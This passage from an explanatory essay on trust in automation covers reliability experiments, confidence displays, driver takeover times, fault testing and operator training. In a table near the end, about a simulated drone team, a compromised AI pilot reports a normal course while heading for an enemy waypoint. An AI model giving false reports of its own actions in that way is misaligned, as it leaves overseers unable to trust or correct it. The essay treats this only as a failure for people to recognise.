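Trust can be particularly hard to build after a poor start. In the colour-identification experiment by Holland and colleagues, described earlier, trust fell in the group whose aid began at 50% reliability, even though the aid was improving. In a second experiment, trust rose when the aid improved from 70% to 100%. Participants had no direct feedback on whether the aid was right, and the images were almost evenly split between blue and orange, which may have made the early improvement hard to see. The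 result might be different where successes are obvious.

Distrust can also spread to automation that never failed. In 2010, David Keller and Stephen Rice gave people separate aids for several gauges in a simulated cockpit. People treated a perfectly reliable aid much like the unreliable one beside it, so their trust lacked what Lee and See call specificity.

### Does the cause of the failure matter?

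Endsley argued that no evidence showed operators responding differently to the different kinds of failure in Skraaning and Jamieson's classification. Older experiments didn't test that classification, but they show that people's responses depend on more than the number of failures.

How operators respond to a failure depends partly on whether they could have done the task themselves. Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson (2006) had people search for targets with an automated aid. Some aids made mistakes only on difficult images, while others also failed on easy ones. People who saw the aid fail on easy images trusted it less, disagreed with it more on difficult images, where they needed it most, and performed worse overall.

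This is a reasonable inference about a human colleague, since a person who can't do simple sums probably can't do calculus, but it can be wrong about a machine. A language model that miscounts the letters in a word may still be excellent at translation, and a self-driving car that brakes for a shadow any driver would ignore may be very good at avoiding collisions at junctions.

Explaining why an aid might err also changes how people react to its mistakes. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) asked students to find camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an aid. Students who saw the aid make mistakes distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased both trust in the aid and use of it, even when these were unwarranted. An explanation can therefore make people more tolerant of an aid's errors without making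 them better at judging when to trust it.

A reason is more useful to people when it tells them when to expect trouble. In 2004, Nasim Bagheri and Greg Jamieson told some participants under what circumstances their automation was less reliable, which helped them catch its failures without harming their other work. In *Human Automation Coordination*, a 2019 thesis on drivers, Hopkins similarly separates unpredictable failures from predictable ones, in which something outside the car suggests that a failure may occur. For example, disappearing lane markings warn the driver of a possible failure, but a sensor can also fail on a clear road without warning.

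The simulated drone experiment compared two causes of failure more directly. Teams coped better with a failed display than with a supposed AI teammate that misunderstood them. But the failures also differed in how easy they were to recognise and what the team could do about them, so the cause alone may not explain the difference.

Different causes of failure can look identical to the operator. Wang and He (2026) describe silent failures of driving automation, in which the car keeps driving without asking the driver to take over, either because it has not detected a hazard or because it has planned a path that conflicts with one. An engineer would repair perception in the first case and planning in the second, but in both cases the driver sees only a car heading for a hazard and has to brake or steer.

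Drivers may be poorly prepared to do so. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports a Macquarie University study in which people using driving automation overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond. They recognised hazards more slowly than people who were actively driving. The UK government's evidence review, *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, found that many drivers had a limited understanding of what such systems could do and of their own responsibilities. A driver who doesn't know that a system struggles with faded lane markings can't treat them as a warning.

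An operator needs to know whether a failure will be visible, whether anything will alert them to it, and whether it is likely to happen again moments later. Knowing which of the five causes is responsible often helps answer these questions, but doesn't settle them. A malfunction, for instance, can be as obvious as a blank screen or as hidden as the loose cable on the *Royal Majesty*.

### Failures on a random schedule

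Shayne Loft points out that most experiments, including his own, give participants a fixed number of failures at random moments, so participants can learn only how often the automation fails. In aviation and defence, he observed that reliability varied with the situation and that experienced operators understood in detail when they would need to step in.

The difference could be large. The machine described earlier meets rare conditions in 1% of its use, and two thirds of its failures happen then. An operator who recognises those conditions and watches closely only then will be watching during two thirds of the failures. If the same number of failures came at random, watching for 1% of the time would cover only 1% of them. Experiments with random failures may therefore make experienced operators look worse than they are.

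The same experiments can also make people look better than they are. Most include several failures in one session, and Loft notes that people are often poor at detecting the first but improve after that. A participant who has seen three failures in half an hour expects a fourth, while a pilot or safety driver may go years before having to catch a first. Experiments with a single failure are therefore very valuable, although each participant provides only one result.

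Random failures are a fair model of noise but a poor model of changing conditions, because operators can often anticipate those changes. Some laboratory studies do tie failures to circumstances. Loft describes experiments with uncrewed vehicles in which the automation works as designed but gives bad advice because the commander's aims have changed, a vehicle is low on fuel, or fog or a roadblock is in the way.

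Driving experiments also cover a narrow range of failures. Hidden or unexpected modes dominated the review by Kanaan and Donmez. Takeovers that could have resulted from faulty logic, programming or hardware were also common, appearing in 22 studies. Many of the takeover scenarios were similar.

Kanaan and Donmez suggest several reasons. Researchers may have to guess how new technology will fail, or lack the money to build more realistic scenarios. Some need only one kind of failure to study their question, such as how quickly people can take the wheel, and others may choose what is convenient. None of this makes an individual study bad. But because hardly any of the studies included a systemic failure, such as working automation acting on false sensor data, they offer little guidance on how a driver would handle the kind of failure that brought down two Boeing 737 MAX jets.

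## Designing for trust that fits the cause of failure

Operators get little practice with failures, so the automation has to help them when something goes wrong. The right help depends on the cause. Taking another reading may correct an error caused by noise, for example, but it won't fix a broken camera. The table lists responses that follow from the definitions of the five causes.

| Cause | What the machine should do | What it should tell the operator | What the operator should do |
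|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Take more readings, and grade its alarms by the strength of the evidence | How confident it is in this particular case | Check doubtful cases against other evidence |
| Changing conditions | Watch for the edge of its design range, and slow down or stop before reaching it | Which limit is approaching, and how soon | Get ready to take over, or avoid the conditions |
| Erratic partner | Make its own intentions obvious, and keep a plan that works if the partner doesn't cooperate | What it expects the partner to do | Confirm what the partner intends, or give way |
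| Malfunction | Test itself, and isolate the broken part | Which function it has lost | Get that function from another source, and arrange a repair |
| Unpredictable future | Forecast probabilities, and keep updating them | How likely each outcome is, and when the forecast will improve | Prepare for more than one outcome |

Researchers have tested some of these responses, such as confidence displays and requests to take over, much more thoroughly than others.

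### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm sounds the same whether the detector has overwhelming evidence of danger or only just enough to reach the threshold, so the operator can't tell how strong the evidence is. In 1988 Robert Sorkin and colleagues proposed likelihood alarms, which use different signals for different probabilities of danger.

With a low threshold, the rare-event detector described earlier caught 99 of 100 events but gave 9,999 false alarms. With a high threshold, it caught 82 and gave 100 false alarms. A graded alarm can use both thresholds at once.

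| Signal | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning (evidence above the high threshold) | 82 | 100 | 45% |
| Caution (evidence between the two thresholds) | 17 | 9,899 | 0.2% |

The operator can respond to the 182 warnings immediately and check the cautions when there is time. But the detector is no more sensitive than before, and an operator who learns to ignore cautions will miss 17 more events.

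### Confidence displays

A display can also show how confident the automation is in each decision. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) point out in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* that operators who know only a system's overall reliability find it hard to decide whether to follow its advice in a particular case.

Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time in half of all cases and 65% of the time in the other half, or 80% overall. A pilot working alone is right 75% of the time in both halves. If the pilot knows only the aid's overall figure, the best policy is to follow the aid every time. If the aid shows which cases are the ones where it is less accurate, the pilot can use their own judgment in those and be right 85% of the time overall.

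McGuirl and Sarter tested such a display on 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half got continual updates on its confidence. The pilots with updates had significantly fewer stalls (losses of lift) caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. Being able to reverse matters because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both cause a stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite. A pilot should lower the nose if the wings have stalled and raise it if the tail has.

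In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) tested a simpler display in a driving simulator. It showed a symbol of an uncertain face when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision (the time before a car hits something if nothing changes) than drivers without it. They also trusted the automation more, even though the symbol signalled its uncertainty.

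In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues tested a more detailed display on 34 drivers. During a 20-minute simulated motorway drive at 70 miles an hour, visibility varied between about 1 kilometre and 91 metres. One group's display showed a beating heart, which sped up from 50 to 140 beats a minute as the fog thickened. In the thickest fog, the car alerted the driver to take control 7 seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle.

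On average, drivers with the display came within 2.8 seconds of a collision, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others. Those with the display didn't take over significantly sooner, so the benefit probably came from knowing more about the traffic around them. Both groups could see the fog, but only drivers with the display trusted the car less as the fog thickened. They seem to have learned from the heartbeat that fog was a problem for the car's sensors as well as for their own eyes.

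Drivers who used the display also reported more effort and did less of their other task, even in clear weather. They spent about 12% of their time looking at the heartbeat, and on a long commute they might stop looking. The display was also idealized, because the heartbeat's rate always matched the fog.

### When the displayed confidence is wrong

Real systems often express more or less confidence than their accuracy justifies. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, first alone and then with advice from an AI. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

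Advice with the correct average confidence raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points. The overconfident AI raised it by only 7.2 points, because people accepted more wrong advice, and the underconfident AI raised it by only 6.5 points, because they rejected more good advice. A 10-point error in confidence in either direction therefore removed around 40% of the benefit. Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident.

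Warning people about the AI's miscalibration did not significantly improve their results. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI's confidence was accurate and gave them feedback on their practice answers. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. People with the overconfident AI accepted less of its wrong advice but rejected more of its good advice. Correcting the display would be more useful. If an AI is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 80%, its designers can make the display show 70%, provided they have a record of its performance in similar conditions.

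Even accurate information about confidence doesn't always help. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports that showing people an AI's confidence made them rely on it less both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their performance did not improve. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) likewise concludes that calibrated trust is not enough to improve performance, and cites an argument that calibration makes no difference when the person and the automation do well and badly on the same cases. In the example of the pilot and the aid, overruling the aid in hard cases helped only because the pilot was right in 75% of them. A pilot who was right in only 65% of them, the same as the aid, would gain nothing.

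Confidence displays may also fail to help supervisors of AI agents decide which work to check. In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, some newer models were hardly better than chance at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures.

### Forecasts that will improve

The right response to a forecast with 70% confidence can depend on why it is uncertain. Another reading may help if the cause is noise, but only waiting will resolve uncertainty about what a pilot will do next, so the display should show when the forecast is likely to improve.

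Whether a controller should wait depends on how much flight time waiting is likely to add. Suppose turning an aircraft early to avoid a possible conflict adds 1 minute to its flight, while turning it late adds 3 minutes. If p is the probability that a turn will be necessary, waiting adds 3p minutes on average, so the controller should turn the aircraft early only if p is above one third. For the two aircraft in the earlier example that are predicted to pass 8 miles apart, the chance of a conflict is 27% at 20 minutes, so the controller should wait. For the pair on a collision course it is 67%, so the controller should turn one of them early. This assumes that a late turn is still safe and that the controller will have time to order it.

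### Warning before the limit

When conditions change gradually, the automation can often respond before it fails. A car that monitors its own limits could work like this.

1. It estimates the condition that matters, such as how far its sensors can detect an obstacle.
2. It compares this with the distance it needs at its current speed.
3. As the margin shrinks, it slows down and tells the driver why.
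4. If it can't stay within its limits, it asks the driver to take over.
5. If the driver doesn't respond, it carries out a fallback, such as pulling over.

The distance a car needs to stop is vt + v²/2a, where v is its speed, t the delay before braking and a the rate at which it slows. At 70 miles an hour, with a delay of half a second and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs 97 metres, which is more than the 91 metres of visibility in the thickest fog in the experiment by Kunze and colleagues. If a driver takes 2.7 seconds to respond, the car needs 166 metres. For that driver to stop within 91 metres, the car would have to slow to about 46 miles an hour before the fog became that thick.

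### How long people take to respond

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves but need a driver as backup. It defines takeover time as the time between the car's request for the driver to take over and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One analysis it cites found an average of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases, with the averages of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars, the average was 1.14 seconds, perhaps because test drivers were watching the road.

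Traffic also affects how quickly drivers take over from the car. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.6 seconds on a quiet road and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic. Traffic makes the driver's decision at that moment harder.

Averages can mislead designers because a few drivers take much longer than the rest. Suppose half of all drivers respond within 2.5 seconds, and the logarithms of their times follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.47. The average is 2.8 seconds, but 5% of drivers take more than 5.4 seconds. Of 10,000 drivers who get a 7-second warning, about 140 would reach the hazard before touching the controls. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, describes earlier research in which some drivers needed up to 15 seconds even in urgent situations.

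Drivers may also take hold of the controls long before they are driving well. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues studied 20 drivers in a simulator and found that their driving took another 15 to 25 seconds to return to normal after the physical takeover. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels 470 to 780 metres in that time.

Longer warnings help up to a point. Schwarz and colleagues describe a test-track study in which drivers took about 2 seconds to respond to a sudden alert but 17 seconds to respond to a staged one, partly because it came with a countdown. If a warning comes very early, though, drivers may see no hazard and treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long its driver will need in the current situation and add a margin. That could work for a construction zone on the car's map, but a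 camera can fail or another driver can run a red light without that much notice. A car that depends on a human backup therefore has to handle such events alone for at least several seconds.

### When stopping is dangerous

A car can usually make itself safer by stopping, but the wrong kind of stop can injure someone. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and, as programmed for side impacts, pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. The car should have stayed where it was, though a car on a railway crossing or in rising floodwater would need to move.

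The choice depends on the risk of each option. Suppose a car with a failing sensor is on a freeway with no hard shoulder. If it stops in its lane, help will take ten minutes to arrive, and each minute carries a 1 in 2,000 chance that another vehicle will hit it, for a total risk of about 1 in 200. If driving slowly to the next exit carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash, the car should drive on. To reach the exit, it must keep enough of its sensing and steering after the failure.

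An aircraft can't stop in flight, so it needs a fallback that keeps it flying, such as a spare computer or a pilot. A fallback that relies on outside help also has to work when many machines need help at once, as Waymo found when requests overwhelmed its staff during the blackout.

### Making intentions clear to partners

People can cooperate with a machine more easily if they can tell what it is about to do. In 2013 the roboticists Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion is what people expect from a robot whose goal they already know, while legible motion helps them work out the goal quickly.

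Suppose a robot arm could be reaching for either of two cups. A straight path to the left cup is predictable, but the first half-second of that motion might be only twice as likely if the arm is reaching for the left cup as if it is reaching for the right. By Bayes' theorem, an observer who first thought both cups equally likely would then be 67% sure that the arm was reaching for the left one. If the arm swings wide to the left, its early motion might be nine times as likely for the left cup, making the observer 90% sure. A car can similarly brake for a pedestrian earlier than it needs to, so that the pedestrian knows it is going to stop.

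Legible behaviour only helps with partners who want to cooperate, so a car also needs a plan that works if its partner doesn't. At 11 miles an hour, with a half-second delay and moderate braking, a car needs 5.6 metres to stop. If it stays at least that far from the crossing point until it has proof that the other driver is yielding, a driver who doesn't yield will delay it by a few seconds instead of causing a crash.

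Shared rules can remove some of the guesswork. After the Überlingen collision, international aviation rules made it clear that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. This remedy was simple because it only required everyone to use the same convention.

The National Academies add that people need to be able to influence an AI teammate as well as see what it is doing. For example, if a driverless car stops on a railway crossing, its passenger needs a way to make it move, even if they know why it stopped.

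### Finding malfunctions and reporting them

Automation can test itself by feeding a known input to each part and checking the output. Testing matters most for backups, because a failed backup causes no trouble until someone needs it. If a backup fails at a constant rate λ and technicians test it every τ hours, the chance that it won't work when needed is about λτ/2. A backup that fails once in 10,000 hours on average has a 5% chance of not working when needed if technicians test it every 1,000 hours, but only about 0.1% if they test it daily. These figures assume that the test would reveal the fault, but the Washington Metro's old track test shows that a test can miss one.

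Engineers can look for less obvious weaknesses by deliberately causing faults, a method called fault injection. The data unit on Malaysia Airlines flight 124 had six accelerometers. Suppose each could fail by reading zero, reading high or drifting. Two accelerometers can fail in 30 orders and nine combinations of failure types, with or without a restart in between, which makes 540 tests. A computer could run them all, and they would have covered the sequence that upset the aircraft. Adding a third failure raises the number to 12,960, so engineers eventually have to choose which sequences to test.

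They also have to inject the right kind of fault. Netflix uses a program called Chaos Monkey to shut down its own servers at random and check that its service keeps running. The fault behind AWS's 2025 outage appeared when one of its Enactors was slow, so engineers would have had to delay an Enactor to reveal it rather than shut one down.

When automation detects a malfunction, its message should name the function the operator has lost. A driver can act on "automatic braking is off", while "radar module fault 17" is more useful to a mechanic. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, describe how the electronic chart on the *Royal Majesty* kept showing the ship on its intended course after the ship lost its satellite position. The chart did not show the officers how good its data were.

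The ship drifted off course by roughly half a mile an hour. A message such as "No satellite position for 10 hours, position may be wrong by 5 miles" would have given the officers a reason to check their position by radar. The satellite receiver did display "DR", for dead reckoning, which means estimating a position from speed and heading. But the letters were small and didn't indicate that the error was growing.

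In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, Mumaw (2024) argues that displays should make the automation's state and behaviour clear even when it is performing as designed. A message that appears only when a part breaks does not help if the automation is correctly following a bad specification. But to decide what else to display, designers need to know how such automation tends to fail.

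### What training can do

Training can give operators some of the practice that reliable automation takes away. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people diagnose faults in a simulated plant with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although some still didn't check enough. Airports give baggage screeners practice at work, using software that occasionally adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and then reveals that it was a test.

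Research by Chelsea DeGuzman and Birsen Donmez (2022) suggests that drivers may understand driving automation better after training on their own responsibilities than after training on its limitations. A list of limitations can be long and hard to remember, but "you must watch the road" applies whatever the limitation.

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, compared two kinds of training in the simulated drone task described earlier. In each of the thirty teams, two participants navigated and took photographs while the supposed AI piloted the drone. The teams trained for a little over an hour and then flew five 40-minute missions, with failures in the last four.

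Ten teams had coordination training. During their practice mission, the pilot offered or requested essential information after 20 seconds instead of 60, to encourage the teams to share information early. Another ten had trust-calibration training, in which they learned that the pilot was still in development, saw it respond late, and were encouraged to repeat their messages. The last ten had ordinary training.

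In Johnson and colleagues' study, teams with coordination training overcame more of the pilot's mistakes than teams with ordinary training (p = 0.024) and photographed targets more efficiently, but they did no better with equipment failures, such as a blank display. Johnson and colleagues had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and trust calibration to help with the pilot's mistakes, but neither prediction held. They suggest that the equipment failures required more flexible teamwork, such as sending a message through a different person, which the coordination training had not included.

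Teams with trust-calibration training reported more trust in the pilot at the end than the other teams, though a longer questionnaire didn't show the same difference. They performed no better than teams with ordinary training, perhaps partly because only the pilot could steer the drone, so participants had to work with it however much they trusted it. Trust affects performance more when people can choose whether to rely on the automation. With only ten teams in each group and several outcomes to compare, the results are less certain than the p-value suggests.

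### Handling a failure before diagnosing it

One of the fifteen commentaries on Skraaning and Jamieson's classification challenges the idea that operators need to know why automation failed. Their immediate job is to stabilize the situation and keep it stable, often by switching the automation off and doing its work by hand. They can investigate the cause once they have time, or leave that to maintenance staff.

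Operators can often respond to a failure without knowing its root cause, but they do need to know which function has gone wrong. The captain of flight 124 disconnected the autopilot without knowing that an accelerometer had failed four years earlier. Boeing's procedure for a 737 whose tail kept adjusting itself was also the same whatever the cause, since pilots could switch off the motor that moved it. But they first had to recognise the problem while other warnings were going off.

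Switching the automation off is not always possible or sufficient. A passenger can't take over a car that has no steering wheel, and a pilot whose aircraft has stalled because of ice may have to choose quickly between opposite responses. Diagnosing the failure first is worth the delay if it would change what the operator does next and the situation will stay safe in the meantime.

The failures that Johnson and colleagues used in their experiment show how this can work. Suppose a team is approaching a target, and the photographer sends the pilot the altitude needed for the picture. Half a minute later, the pilot asks for it again. The pilot may have misunderstood, or the message may not have arrived. In either case the photographer should resend it, which takes a few seconds and does no harm. The team can then tell from what happens next whether it needs to do something else.

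| What the team sees next | What has gone wrong | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot repeats the same question | The pilot doesn't understand the message | Keep sending accurate information until it does |
| The pilot asks for the drone's current speed and altitude | The pilot's display has lost its flight data | Read the figures from another screen and keep sending them |
| The photographer gets an error message | The link from the photographer to the pilot is down | Send messages through the navigator |
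| The drone heads for an enemy waypoint while the pilot reports a normal course | An attacker has taken control | Report it to the intelligence contact through a separate channel |

The right action now depends on the cause. Persistence works if the pilot has misunderstood, but if the link is dead, it could waste all seven minutes the team has to overcome the failure. Persistence would be worse during an attack, because the team would keep negotiating with a pilot whose messages were false. Training people only to persist would prepare them for the first failure in the table but could make them slower to recognise the last.

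In each case, the team recovers by getting the drone back on course, if necessary, and taking a good photograph. If the pilot's display goes blank, they read the altitude from another screen whether the cause is a loose cable or faulty code, but the technician who repairs the display before the next mission needs to know which it was.
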